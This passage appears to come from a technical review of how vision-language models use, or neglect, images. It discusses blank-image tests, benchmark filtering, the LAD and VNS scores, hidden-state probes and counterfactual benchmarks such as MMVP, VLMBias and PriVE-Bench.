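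Similar evidence comes from a text-only benchmark. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed models the four answer options from each item of a Ukrainian exam for judges, without the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right option 38.3% of the time, against 25% by chance. Ovcharov then deleted the items that the model answered correctly this way in at least five of eight orderings of the options. This filter alone brought its score on the remaining 8,128 items down to 20.4%, clearly below chance.

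The other part of the objection, that the wording of the remaining items misleads models in general, has less support. If it were true, models that took no part in the filtering should also fall below chance. Ovcharov tested 18 such models and corrected for each one's preference for a particular option position. Four scored well above chance, and the others scored close to it. The highest scorer, GPT-5.6, picked the right option for 51.5% of the items. So the filter had mainly selected against the habits of one model. Running a fourth model on the 240 questions without images would be an equivalent check for MicroVQA.

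Asadi and colleagues warn that B-Clean scores are not absolute and that models left out of the cleaning should not be compared with those included. A model left out would have an unfair advantage because the questions it guesses correctly were not removed.

B-Clean also discards many sound questions. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time, so the procedure would delete about half of a benchmark in which every question required its image. With ten models it would delete 89%. On MicroVQA, the images raised GPT-5.1's total from 456 right answers to about 641, a net gain of 185. Only 37 of that gain came from the 240 questions that survived. The other four fifths came from questions that B-Clean had deleted, often because another model had guessed the answer.

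*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) uses a more lenient rule. It deletes a question when a panel of models reaches an average score of at least two thirds without the image, so one model's lucky guess is not enough to remove it. It also deletes questions that every model answers correctly with the image. Together, the two rules removed 30% of the items in 43 benchmarks, while B-Clean removed about 75% of each benchmark it processed.

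Model rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks after B-Clean. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 fell from 76.0% to 67.1% while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 68%, so the two swapped places. Better guessing does not explain GPT-5.1's larger drop, because it had made fewer correct guesses than Gemini 2.5 Pro (829 against 858). When comparing models, it is safer to keep all the questions and report each model's benefit and harm rates, with B-Clean as a secondary check.

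## Testing whether the model registers what it is shown

Comparing accuracy with and without the images shows how much a model's answers depend on them, but not whether the model registered that a picture was missing. Registering a missing picture and making out fine detail in a real one need separate tests, because a model can do one without the other. The two Qwen3-VL models that Hong and Quan tested nearly always refuse to answer questions about a black image. But in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a much larger Qwen3-VL model solved only 32.4% of visual questions that people find easy.

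### How Latent Anomaly Detection works

If a model registers that an image is blank, sentences that report this should become more probable. Hong and Quan call such sentences refusal anchors. They feed each anchor to the model after the photograph and again after the black image, with the same question, and calculate its mean per-token log-probability $S$ both times. The Latent Anomaly Detection (LAD) score is the largest gain that any anchor makes:

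$$\text{LAD} = \max_{a \in A}\,\big[\,S(a \mid \text{black image}, Q) - S(a \mid \text{photograph}, Q)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the set of anchors, $a$ is one of them and $Q$ is the question. Suppose "The image is completely black." has a mean of −4.0 with the photograph and −0.8 with the black image. Its gain is −0.8 − (−4.0) = 3.2. If no other anchor has a larger gain, LAD is 3.2, which is above the threshold of 1.5.

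A gain of 1.5 makes each token about 4.5 times as probable on average ($e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$). The gain of 3.2 in the example makes each token about 25 times as probable, a rise from roughly 2% to 45%. These factors multiply across tokens, so a six-token anchor as a whole has to become about 8,000 times as probable to reach the threshold.

LAD measures a change in log-probability, so a sentence can have a high LAD and still be improbable. A rise from −9 to −6 per token gives a LAD of 3.0, although each token still has a probability of only about 0.25%. This helps explain why Pixtral-12B has a mean LAD of 3.12 but acknowledges the blank image in only 2 of 1,000 replies.

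Because LAD is a maximum, adding anchors can only raise it. When Hong and Quan expanded the set from six to 13 anchors, Pixtral-12B's share of perceptual blindness fell from 4.8% to 2.3%. Shares based on different sets of anchors are therefore not directly comparable.

### Which sentences work as anchors

The table lists the six original anchors. Hong and Quan re-scored three models using one anchor at a time, and the figures are the percentages of labels that matched those produced with all six.

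| Anchor used alone | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The image is completely black." | 99.8 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| "The image shows a black background." | 99.1 | 100.0 | 63.8 |
| "The image is not visible." | 77.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| "There are no objects visible in the image." | 60.1 | 74.5 | 18.0 |
| "The image does not provide enough information." | 39.9 | 59.1 | 21.0 |
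| "I cannot determine the answer from this image." | 3.8 | 18.7 | 7.0 |

They summarise the results by saying that any one sentence about the state of the image reproduces at least 95% of the labels. That is usually true, but the 63.8% in the table is an exception, and their appendix contains others. "The picture is entirely black." reproduces 93.3% of Pixtral-12B's labels, and "The image appears to be blank." reproduces 85.3% of Pixtral-12B's and 91.4% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

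Three sentences about what the model can see or determine, including "I cannot determine the answer from this image.", do far worse, reproducing between 4% and 29% of the labels. They are about as probable with the photograph as with the black image, so LAD stays low. If the quoted sentence were the only anchor, 96.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's pairs would count as perceptual blindness, compared with 0.1% when all six anchors are used.

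Long sentences can also fail. Hong and Quan tried anchors taken from the models' own replies to black images, and two of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's sentences reproduced only 42.2% of its labels, although both describe the image as black. The likely reason is that once the model has received the word "black", the rest of the sentence is fairly probable whatever the image, and these extra tokens lower the average gain.

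Replacing all six anchors with paraphrases preserved 95.8% of the labels for Pixtral-12B and at least 99.8% for the two Qwen models. Pixtral-12B was more sensitive to losing its best anchor, "The image is completely black." Without it, the model's perceptual blindness rose from 4.8% to 22.8%. Hong and Quan therefore recommend using at least two anchors that describe the state of the image.

Changing the anchors can leave most labels the same but reorder the scores. With "This image contains no visible objects." as the anchor, 96.1% of Qwen3-VL-8B's labels stay the same, but the rank correlation between the new and original scores is only 0.15. The labels match because nearly every pair is well above the threshold. A developer who wants to rank answers by LAD should therefore use the same set of anchors throughout.

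### What a probe finds in the hidden states

Hong and Quan also tested whether the models' internal activations differ when the image is missing. A language model updates each token's hidden state, a list of numbers, at every layer. They recorded the hidden state of the last text token for 1,000 questions, once with the photographs and once with black images. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart and scored it on examples it had not been trained on.

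In eight of the nine models, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was at least 0.996 at every layer. Llama-3.2-11B, which brings in the image through extra attention layers, started at 0.19 and reached 1.00 by the fourth layer. Chance is 0.5 here, although the paper describes 0.19 as chance. A score that far below chance probably means the image had not yet reached the text token. The two hidden states for a question would then be identical, and a probe that had learned to label one of them "photograph" would wrongly give the other the same label.

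The experiment had two controls. In one, noise images replaced the black ones, and the probes still reached at least 0.99. In the other, the researchers used only hidden states from real photographs and randomly assigned one label to half of them and the other label to the rest. Probes on three models averaged between 0.478 and 0.486, and none exceeded 0.53 at any layer.

The control with random labels shows that the probes did not succeed by memorising their training examples. It can't show that they detect a missing picture specifically, because two random halves of a set of photographs don't differ in any consistent way. A probe might separate indoor from outdoor scenes just as easily. The black images differ only in size, so the probe may be detecting visual features that never vary. A stricter control would train the probe on black images and test it on noise. If the probe still worked,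 the model would have some common signal for "no picture".

### What the perceptual-blindness label can mean

The probes succeed even on Molmo2-4B, which accounts for most cases of perceptual blindness, so the category is hard to interpret as the encoder failure that Hong and Quan describe. Results from the next test in the scheme, the Visual Necessity Score (VNS), also count against that interpretation. When the researchers dropped the LAD test, 284 of the 500 perceptually blind pairs passed the VNS test, meaning that blanking the image had substantially changed the answer's probabilities.

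Molmo2-4B's label also depends heavily on the threshold. Its mean LAD is 1.58, just above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 would cut its share of perceptual blindness from 42.8% to at most about 8%. So in most of the pairs labelled blind, the best anchor became more probable, by a factor of roughly 2.7 to 4.5 per token. The wording tests did not include Molmo2-4B, but removing one anchor shifted Pixtral-12B's labels and would probably shift the labels of a model this close to the threshold more.

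The results also depend on the type of blank image. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's rate of perceptual blindness is 0% with black images and 19.0% with noise, although its share of invented answers only rises from 14.2% to 17.6%. Noise requires different anchors, which may again explain some of the difference.

The label therefore describes only the result for the chosen sentences, and it is weak grounds for retraining the encoder. Molmo2-4B seems to lack a strong link between its internal signal of a blank image and the words that report one.

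The paper includes two worked examples of perceptual blindness, and neither looks like an encoder failure. In one, Phi-3.5-Vision was asked whether a large vehicle was to the right or the left of a parked one. The correct answer was "left", but the model answered "Right" when given the photograph, the black image, the noise and an unrelated photograph. LAD was 0.55, so the best anchor became only 1.7 times as probable per token. VNS was 1.02, just above its threshold of 1.0. Without the LAD test, the pair would count as visual sycophancy, and with a slightly lower VNS it would count as a language shortcut, which is the category that best fits the four identical answers.

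The other case is harder to reconcile with the label. Hong and Quan showed Pixtral-12B an open suitcase full of clothes and asked, "Why would you use this bag?" It correctly answered that the bag was for travel. With the black image it replied "B. To hold your lunch.", as if the question were multiple choice, though it had been given no options. With noise it described a see-through mesh bag for small items such as screws, perhaps because of the texture. With an unrelated photograph it described a bag on a motorcycle. LAD was 0.02, so no anchor gained anything, but VNS was 1.31 and the answer changed with every image. The model clearly responded to the images but did not become more likely to report that one was blank.

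### Image pairs that an encoder confuses

Tests of fine detail use real or drawn pictures and compare the model's answer with the correct one. MMVP, the benchmark in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, consists of 300 questions about pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically. Its logic is that if two visibly different pictures have nearly the same encoding, the encoder must have represented at least one of them ambiguously. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so it can't score by always giving the same answer.

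GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation, viewpoint and quantity. The researchers then tested ten CLIP-type encoders in isolation by having them match pictures to short descriptions. The best one matched 39.3% of the pairs correctly. Larger encoders and more training data helped with only two patterns, colour and condition. The largest encoder, with about 5 billion parameters, scored 33.3%, lower than some encoders a fifth of its size.

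The researchers also changed the encoder's output and measured the effect, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. They mixed CLIP's features with those of DINOv2, the image-only encoder they had used to find the pairs. With a larger share of DINOv2 features, the model answered MMVP questions better but followed instructions less well. The lack of visual detail in CLIP's features therefore limited these models, although DINOv2, which captured more detail, worked less well with the language model.

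MMVP does not measure how often encoders cause errors in general, because the researchers selected pictures that CLIP confuses. Two encodings with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart, which may be enough for a classifier to distinguish them. A later benchmark, *AMVICC*, adapted the MMVP questions to test 11 multimodal models and three image generators. Both kinds of model shared many failures, but some were specific to one model.

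### Circles, lines and the number five

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues drew their own pictures, so models could not have memorised the answers. The best of the four leading models they tested in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 77.84% across seven tasks. To check whether the wording of the questions had caused the errors, the researchers moved the overlapping shapes apart and kept the wording the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles rose from 66% to 100%, so its errors came from the overlap rather than from the wording or an inability to count that high.

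Some of the errors on this vision test reflected a language prior more than a failure of sight. All four models counted five overlapping circles well, but most of them failed almost completely at six or more. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a larger group, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the five rings of the Olympic logo. Pentagons in the same arrangement produced a much weaker preference for five.

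The probes on two small open models were almost always right. The models' own answers were right for 73 to 84% of the circle pairs and 33 to 38% of the line drawings, where guessing gives 33%. The comparison favours the probes, because each one was trained on thousands of examples of its task. The probes' accuracy shows that the detail was available to the language model, but not that the language model could have used it without similar training.

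The LLaVA-OneVision models with 0.5 and 72 billion parameters have the same encoder, but the larger one was much better at identifying a circled letter. This also suggests that the language model is a source of the failures. Longer reasoning did not help. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 71.59% on the seven tasks, compared with 72.75% for the ordinary version.

### Where the detail gets lost

Chandhok and colleagues took this approach further in 2025 with probes at three points in each model. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

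| Task | Encoder probe (%) | Connector probe (%) | Output probe (%) | Written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

Chandhok and colleagues conclude that failures in fine-grained recognition and counting come from the language model, and failures in spatial arrangement from the encoder. The evidence on dog breeds is convincing. Accuracy fell by more than 60 points between the connector and the output, and only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds. In the related LLaVA-NeXT, using a language model almost five times as large raised written accuracy on breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, still far below the 91% reached by the encoder probe. Chandhok and colleagues attribute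 the failure to the joint training of the connector and the language model rather than to a lack of knowledge about dogs.

The evidence against the encoder is weaker. On spatial arrangement, the written answers were more accurate than the probe on the encoder, and the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 reached 74.0%. A language model without the pictures scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the extra information must have come from the image through the encoder. The probe probably missed it because the researchers averaged the encoder's features over the whole picture, which discards much of the information about location. A low probe score alone therefore doesn't show that an encoder lost information, especially if the probe received only an average.

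Quantity is one of the patterns that CLIP handles badly in MMVP, which is consistent with the high probe scores for counting because the two tests use different images. Chandhok and colleagues used synthetic scenes with at most four objects, while MMVP uses photographs chosen because CLIP confuses them.

### Results from 2026

All these probing results come from small or older open models. For the strongest current models, researchers have only the models' answers. Su and colleagues published their benchmark of 2,876 questions in November 2026. They required three people to solve each question independently and removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of eight models, at 65.6%. It did well at tracing lines (84.0%) and judging mirror images (79.7%), but no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions.

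The scoring is lenient, since one correct answer in three attempts is enough. But the researchers made the test harder by discarding questions that models already answered reliably. The scores therefore cover only the harder questions that were left and cannot serve as error rates for ordinary use.

*GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine local cues into a whole figure. On the same 60 items, GPT-5.5 scored 18.33%, Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30.00% and two people averaged 66.67%. Two people are too few to give a reliable human reference score. On one family of tasks in the full benchmark, the best model scored 88.24%, above the human average of 71.43%.

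Neither benchmark can identify the cause of an error. Su and colleagues point out that a wrong answer may also come from a misread question, faulty reasoning or a mistake by the judge. In one of their examples, a speech bubble in a comic panel contains the misspelt word "cirto". Four models transcribed it three times each, and all 12 answers were "Grito", the Spanish word for "shout". The models may have been unable to make out the letters, or may have read them and corrected the spelling.

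Changing the picture can help separate these explanations. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) alters classic visual illusions so that the correct answer reverses, and many models still give the original answer. In the speech bubble, a researcher could replace the word with a meaningless string of letters in the same style. If the model transcribes the string correctly, it can make out letters in that style, so its "Grito" more likely came from its expectations about the word.

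## Testing whether the answer depends on the image

A model may detect that an image is blank and still give the same answer it would have given with the photograph. Hong and Quan test for this with the Visual Necessity Score (VNS), which compares the model's next-token probabilities with the photograph and with the blank image.

### How the Visual Necessity Score works

VNS uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The calculation covers every token that could come next. For each one, divide its probability with the photograph by its probability with the black image, take the logarithm, and multiply by the probability with the photograph. The sum is the divergence at that position:

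$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel B) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{B(w)}$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ with the photograph, and $B(w)$ is its probability with the black image. The sum is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it has no upper limit. At the threshold of 1.0, the tokens that the model would write with the photograph are on average about 2.7 times as probable with it as with the black image.

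Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1. With the black image, both are 0.5. The divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$$

This score is below the threshold, so the pair counts as a language shortcut, even though the model went from near-even odds without the photograph to a fairly confident answer with it. The probability of "yes" would have to fall below about 0.24 for the score to reach 1.0.

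The score is much higher when the probability moves from "yes" to the start of a refusal:

| First word of the answer | With the photograph | With the black image | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.60 |
| "No" | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| "The", as in "The image is black" | 0.02 | 0.90 | −0.08 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.56 |

Nearly all of the total comes from the fall in the probability of "yes". The rise in the probability of "The" has little effect on it, because the formula weights each word by its probability with the photograph. For the same reason, swapping the two images in the first example would give 0.51 instead of 0.37.

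Refusals produce such high scores that VNS partly measures how readily a model refuses. The two Qwen3-VL models nearly always refuse and have the highest means (2.81 and 2.70), while Molmo2-4B almost never refuses and has the lowest (1.18). A higher mean is therefore weak evidence that a model makes better use of photographs.

An answer can also change completely without reaching the threshold. In the fire-engine example of visual sycophancy, the probability of "red" fell from 0.92 to 0.30 and the model answered "yellow". That one word contributes a divergence of only about 0.9, so unless other words in the answer changed more, the published threshold would classify the pair as a language shortcut.

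### Averaging over the words that change most

Most words in an answer depend little on the image. After "The fire", for example, the word "engine" is nearly certain whatever the image shows. An average over the whole answer would mostly reflect such words, so Hong and Quan average only over the 30% of positions with the largest divergence.

Suppose a ten-token answer has divergences of 2.1, 1.2 and 0.9 at three positions and 0.1 at each of the other seven. The pair would be classified as a language shortcut if the divergence is averaged over all ten positions, which gives 0.49, but not if it is averaged over the top three, which gives 1.4.

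In the seven models whose token positions were analysed, answers averaged 37 tokens, and the largest divergence came at about the eleventh. The image thus tends to have its main effect early in the answer, and later words mostly follow from earlier ones.

The rule reduces dilution but doesn't remove it. In a 58-token answer, the top 30% is 17 positions. If only two of them depend on the image, with a divergence of 4 each, and the other 15 have a divergence of 0.1, the average is 0.56. Long answers could therefore look like shortcuts just because they are long. This doesn't seem to explain the published results, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the longest answers and had few shortcuts (4.7%), while Phi-3.5-Vision gave the shortest and had the most (39.8%).

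To check the scores against visible behaviour, two people who did not know the scores compared the models' answers to the photograph and to the black image for 150 pairs. Where the two agreed, the mean VNS was 1.92 if the final answer had changed or disappeared and 1.06 if it had stayed the same. A randomly chosen changed answer had a higher VNS than a randomly chosen unchanged one about 75% of the time (area under the curve 0.749), compared with 50% by chance.

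The relationship is real but loose. Even the average unchanged answer scored just above the threshold. The annotators found a changed or missing final answer in 48.8% of the pairs labelled as language shortcuts, so the label does not mean that the model gave the same answer twice.

The overall share of language shortcuts depends partly on the choice of threshold, which is close to the 25th percentile of all scores. Differences between groups are more informative. The share was 25.4% for spatial questions and 24.3% for questions requiring outside knowledge, compared with 14.6% for counting and 11.4% for questions about whether an object is present. Model size had no consistent effect. The share fell from 27.5% to 4.7% between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL but rose from 21.2% to 34.7% between the 11B and 90B versions of Llama-3.2.

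### Shortcuts that are correct answers

Hong and Quan publish four examples of language shortcuts. All four models answered correctly with the photograph and gave the same or nearly the same answer with a black image.

| Question | Model | Answer to the black image | Answer to an unrelated photograph | VNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a skis in the image?" | Llama-3.2-11B | There are no skis | No, there is a bicycle | 0.21 |
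| "What does Fidelity specialize in?" | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Investment and financial services | The same | 0.06 |
| "Does the car in front of the hill look white and large?" | Molmo2-4B | Yes | Yes | 0.01 |
| Is the young child to the right or the left of the person wearing a shirt? | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Left | No child is visible | 0.13 |

"No, there are no skis in the image" is true of both the original photograph and a black image. A model that examined both perfectly could therefore give the same answer twice and get a VNS near zero. The same problem affects every question about an object absent from the original photograph. The model tested here appears to have used its input, because it mentioned a bicycle in the unrelated photograph and described the noise image as pixelated and multicoloured.

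By contrast, the model's answer to the question about Fidelity, a financial company, did not depend on the image and didn't need to. Calling this a failure would penalise the model for using general knowledge. Hong and Quan acknowledge that some questions can legitimately be answered this way, but their scheme has no separate category for such answers.

A black image doesn't show where the child is, so "left" was a guess. The table that defines the categories describes a language shortcut as an answer distribution that "ignores the image". That is too broad for this model, which correctly reported that the unrelated photograph contained no child. Only the car question fully fits the description, because Molmo2-4B answered "yes" for every image, including noise.

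A high VNS shows that the image affected the answer, but the image may have led the model away from the reference. In one published case of visual sycophancy, where VNS was 1.29, the question was about a white cream served with other foods, and the reference answer was "sour cream". The model answered sour cream when it had the black image, but when it had the photograph, it called the cream a dip, probably ranch dressing.

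Before using VNS to find visual neglect, a developer should remove questions a model can answer from general knowledge and questions whose correct answer is also true of a black image. Repeating the test with an unrelated photograph would then separate models like Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the child example from models that do not respond to any image.

### Scores with a direction

VNS measures the size of a change but not whether the change helped. *VisNec* (2026), a method for choosing training examples, does this by using the correct answer. It computes the model's loss, which is lower the more probable the model finds that answer, with and without the image. The score is the difference:

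$$\text{VisNec} = \text{loss without the image} - \text{loss with the image}$$

In the first yes/no example, VNS is 0.37 whichever answer is correct. If "yes" is correct, adding the image lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.11, so VisNec is about 0.59. If "no" is correct, adding the image raises the loss from 0.69 to 2.30, so VisNec is −1.61. A positive VisNec means the image helped, a score near zero means the model did as well without it, and a negative score means the image made the correct answer less probable. The drawback is that VisNec can't be computed without a correct answer.

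A low VNS also doesn't distinguish a confident expectation from a guess. Two models whose probabilities stay the same both score zero, even if one gives its answer a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.40. The score in *BTS* (2026), short for blind trust syndrome, combines the agreement between the two distributions with the probability of the chosen token when the image is absent. With complete agreement, the score equals that probability, so the two models would score 0.95 and 0.40. The score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure agreement. This divergence compares each distribution with their average, so their order doesn't matter.

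None of these scores solves a more basic problem with removing cues. Meivar and colleagues point out that if several cues support the same answer, removing one may change nothing, even if the model was using it. Most fire engines are red, so a photograph of one usually matches general knowledge. A model that used the photograph could answer "red" with almost the same confidence before and after the removal, and so could a model that ignored it. Telling the two apart requires a photograph that contradicts general knowledge.

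### Pictures that contradict expectation

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built VLMBias, a benchmark of pictures of familiar things with one detail altered, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. For the logo, they asked a neutral question about the number of stripes. They defined in advance the answer expected from common knowledge, so they count "three" as biased and "five" as merely wrong.

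They tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. These are the average accuracies:

| Subject | What was unusual | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12 |
| Car and shoe logos | A different number of stripes, circles or other elements | 6.13 |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25 |
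| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26 |
| Optical illusions | The correct answer reversed in half of the pictures | 50.87 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 |

Mean accuracy across the seven subjects was 17.05%. Biased answers made up 75.70% of responses, and other errors 7.25%. The illusion score includes the unaltered versions, which slightly raises the mean. On altered illusions alone, accuracy was 23.74%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

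All five models scored 100% on the unaltered pictures, which shows that they knew the subjects but not that they could count the details. A model that never counts would also say that a puma has four legs. The researchers got better evidence by removing the background, which raised accuracy to 38.14% and reduced biased answers to 35.12%, so the familiar surroundings had encouraged the usual answer. But other errors rose from about 7% to 27%. Roughly half of the biased answers that disappeared became different wrong answers, which suggests that weak counting was also a cause.

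The encoders do not seem to be the main obstacle, since a probe on their features identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. Asking the models to check their answers or to rely on the image alone helped only slightly. Two models trained specifically to count did better. They averaged 36.02% accuracy and gave biased answers less than half as often.

As reasoning got longer, accuracy on some of the questions rose to about 40% and then fell. Models may reason longer about the questions that are hardest for them, so this does not prove that reasoning too long causes errors. The questions were not trivial for the human participants either, who scored between about 45% and 96% under a time limit.

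A blank-image test could miss this kind of failure, as with the five-legged pig, because the model does use the picture to recognise the animal.

### How often models follow the prior

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to more kinds of question. Its benchmark, PriVE-Bench, contains 1,469 altered pictures based on 722 originals. The altered pictures cover missing object parts, counts, fashion logos, the features of common objects, and brain scans in which the tumour region comes from a different type of scan. Questions are yes/no, multiple-choice or open-ended.

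Each answer counts as correct, biased or other. The share of biased answers is the prior-following error rate:

$$\text{PFER} = \frac{\text{answers that match the usual but wrong expectation}}{\text{all scored answers}}$$

| Model | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy on altered pictures | PFER on altered pictures | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | 51.0 | 2.3 |
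| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3 | 31.6 | 66.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7 | 40.3 | 58.8 | 0.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8 | 27.5 | 68.6 | 3.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1 | 37.5 | 59.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9 | 39.7 | 53.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2 | 30.5 | 61.1 | 8.4 |

Even the two Qwen3-VL models, for all their refusals on black images, follow the prior on well over half of the altered pictures.

These rates are not estimates for ordinary use, because the main prompts remind the model of the usual fact before asking the question. This makes the test harder and mixes the effect of the model's own expectation with the effect of a suggestion in the text. Vo and colleagues avoided this by using neutral wording. Another reason for caution is that models got between 16% and 39% of the questions on originals wrong, even though the expected answer is correct there, so some questions must be difficult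 or unclear for other reasons.

Sun and colleagues then tried to make the evidence easier to find. When models received the original and altered pictures together, seven of the eight became more accurate. GPT-5 gained 7.8 points, but Gemma-3-12B lost 8.0. Crops and enlarged views of the relevant region helped both closed models. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.8 points with enlarged views, and its PFER fell by 10.6. Most of the open models gained nothing or became less accurate, even though the researchers had chosen the right region for them.

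PFER should not be reported alone, because it can fall when a model gives more answers of the third type, unclear or off-target, rather than more correct ones. With crops, InternVL3.5-38B's PFER fell by 2.8 points, but its accuracy also fell by 5.7 points, and its unclear or off-target answers rose by 8.5.

### HallusionBench and its paired questions

HallusionBench, which Guan and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to separate errors driven by language from visual errors. Some of its yes/no questions cannot be answered without the picture. Others can be answered from general knowledge, which the picture either adds to or contradicts. The researchers edited charts, maps and other figures by hand to change the correct answer, then asked the same question about both versions.

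The pattern of answers suggests why a model failed. Suppose a chart ranks countries by some quantity, and the edited version swaps the first two. A model that names the usual leader for both charts, and also when shown no chart, is relying on what it learned from text. A model that has no fixed expectation but misreads a chart has made a visual error. The strictest scoring gives credit only if the model answers correctly for every version of the picture, so a model that always says "yes" scores low.

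The best HallusionBench score in Vo and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks is 31.4%, by GPT-4V, a 2023 model, so it is not a good estimate for current models. On two later yes/no benchmarks in the same comparison, VLind-Bench and PhD-ccs, GPT-4o scored 89.4% and 81.2%. The best score on VLMBias was 20.25%, so success on yes/no questions about strange pictures did not carry over to counting their details. HallusionBench is still useful as a second dataset, and Hong and Quan used 200 of its questions to check whether their thresholds transfer.

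Vo and colleagues object that many earlier benchmarks put the false expectation into the question itself, as in "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" for a picture of a giant mouse. The model's answer may then reflect the wording rather than its general knowledge. HallusionBench reduces this problem by keeping the wording fixed when it compares versions of a picture, but the wording can still influence the answers.

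### Evidence that a model underweights the image

If a model gives the usual answer to an unusual picture, it may have given the picture too little weight, or it may have failed to make out the unusual detail. Adding a conflicting statement to the text can help distinguish these causes, provided the researcher also varies how reliable the picture is.

Xie and Alanwar did this with six VLMs, using a method from the study of human perception. An ideal observer weights each source by its reliability. Suppose a caption gives a tower's height as 40 metres and the picture suggests 60. If the picture is three times as reliable, the best estimate is 55 metres. If blurring makes the picture only as reliable as the caption, the best estimate falls to 50 metres.

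The models adjusted how much they relied on the picture in the right direction, but by only 11 to 82% of the ideal amount, and many answers copied the text. A model that adjusts too little may rely too little on a sharp picture and too much on a blurred one. The copied answers are stronger evidence of visual neglect, at least where the picture was clear.

Xie and Alanwar's work on robot controllers suggests how neglect arises. In a scene where only the instruction identified the task, one controller followed it in 97% of trials. In scenes whose layout also identified the task, the controller never followed an instruction for a different task. It had apparently learned to ignore words that added nothing to the layout. Conversely, when the researchers added a visual tag that identified the task to every training frame, the controller never learned to use it, because the instructions were already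 enough to fit the data. A VLM trained on many questions that need no picture could learn to neglect pictures in the same way, though the robot experiments do not test this directly.

A model can also neglect only part of a picture, which a single score for the whole image would hide. Meivar and colleagues altered photographs in several ways before asking models for an object's size. Showing a different object from the same scene significantly reduced accuracy in 8 of 12 models, by up to 20.3 points, so most models' answers depended on which object was there. Only six models did better when shown the object itself than when shown a random patch of equal area. Bending the scene's straight lines, which disturbs perspective, had little effect on most models.

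For models that write out their reasoning, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* proposes counting how often the visual claims still appear when the image is removed. If a model describes a shadow on a lung both with and without the scan, the description is poor evidence that the model used the scan.

Many researchers look instead at attention, the set of weights that determines how much each token draws on the earlier ones. Low attention to the visual tokens does not by itself show that the model neglects the picture, because there is no natural standard for "low". In a prompt with 2,560 visual tokens and 40 text tokens, equal attention to every token would put 98% of the total on the image, but a model might need only a few of the visual tokens to answer.

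*VisER* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews further problems with using attention as evidence. Attention varies between layers and between the attention heads within a layer. Some visual tokens receive a large share of attention whatever the question, and attention may concentrate on the background instead of the object. Neither a high nor a low share therefore shows whether the model used the relevant evidence.

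Their own experiments show that attention still has some value. They tested how well various signals separate real objects from invented ones in models' descriptions of photographs. Across eight models, attention to the image had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.86. The probability of the object's name, another common signal, had an AUC between 0.58 and 0.70. Attention did better in seven of the eight models, but its performance varied too much between models to trust it in a new one without a separate check.

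Hasanebrahimi and colleagues propose a score that compares how strongly the image and the preceding text each support a word. After describing a sink and a mirror, a model may add a toothbrush because toothbrushes belong in bathrooms. The score uses internal activations that resemble the word "toothbrush" to estimate the image's support, and the word's similarity to earlier words to estimate the text's support. It divides the image's support by the sum of the two. Combining this score with a second one for evidence of the specific object gave an AUC between 0.80 and 0.86 on the same eight models.

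The ratio is still an indirect measure. The two kinds of similarity come from different parts of the model, so a value of 0.5 does not mean that half of the support came from the picture. A researcher can test a suspicion raised by attention or by this ratio by editing the relevant region of the image. If the model still describes a white toothbrush after the researcher recolours it green, the model is not using the toothbrush's colour, however much attention that region receives.

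## Telling a fabricated answer from a refusal

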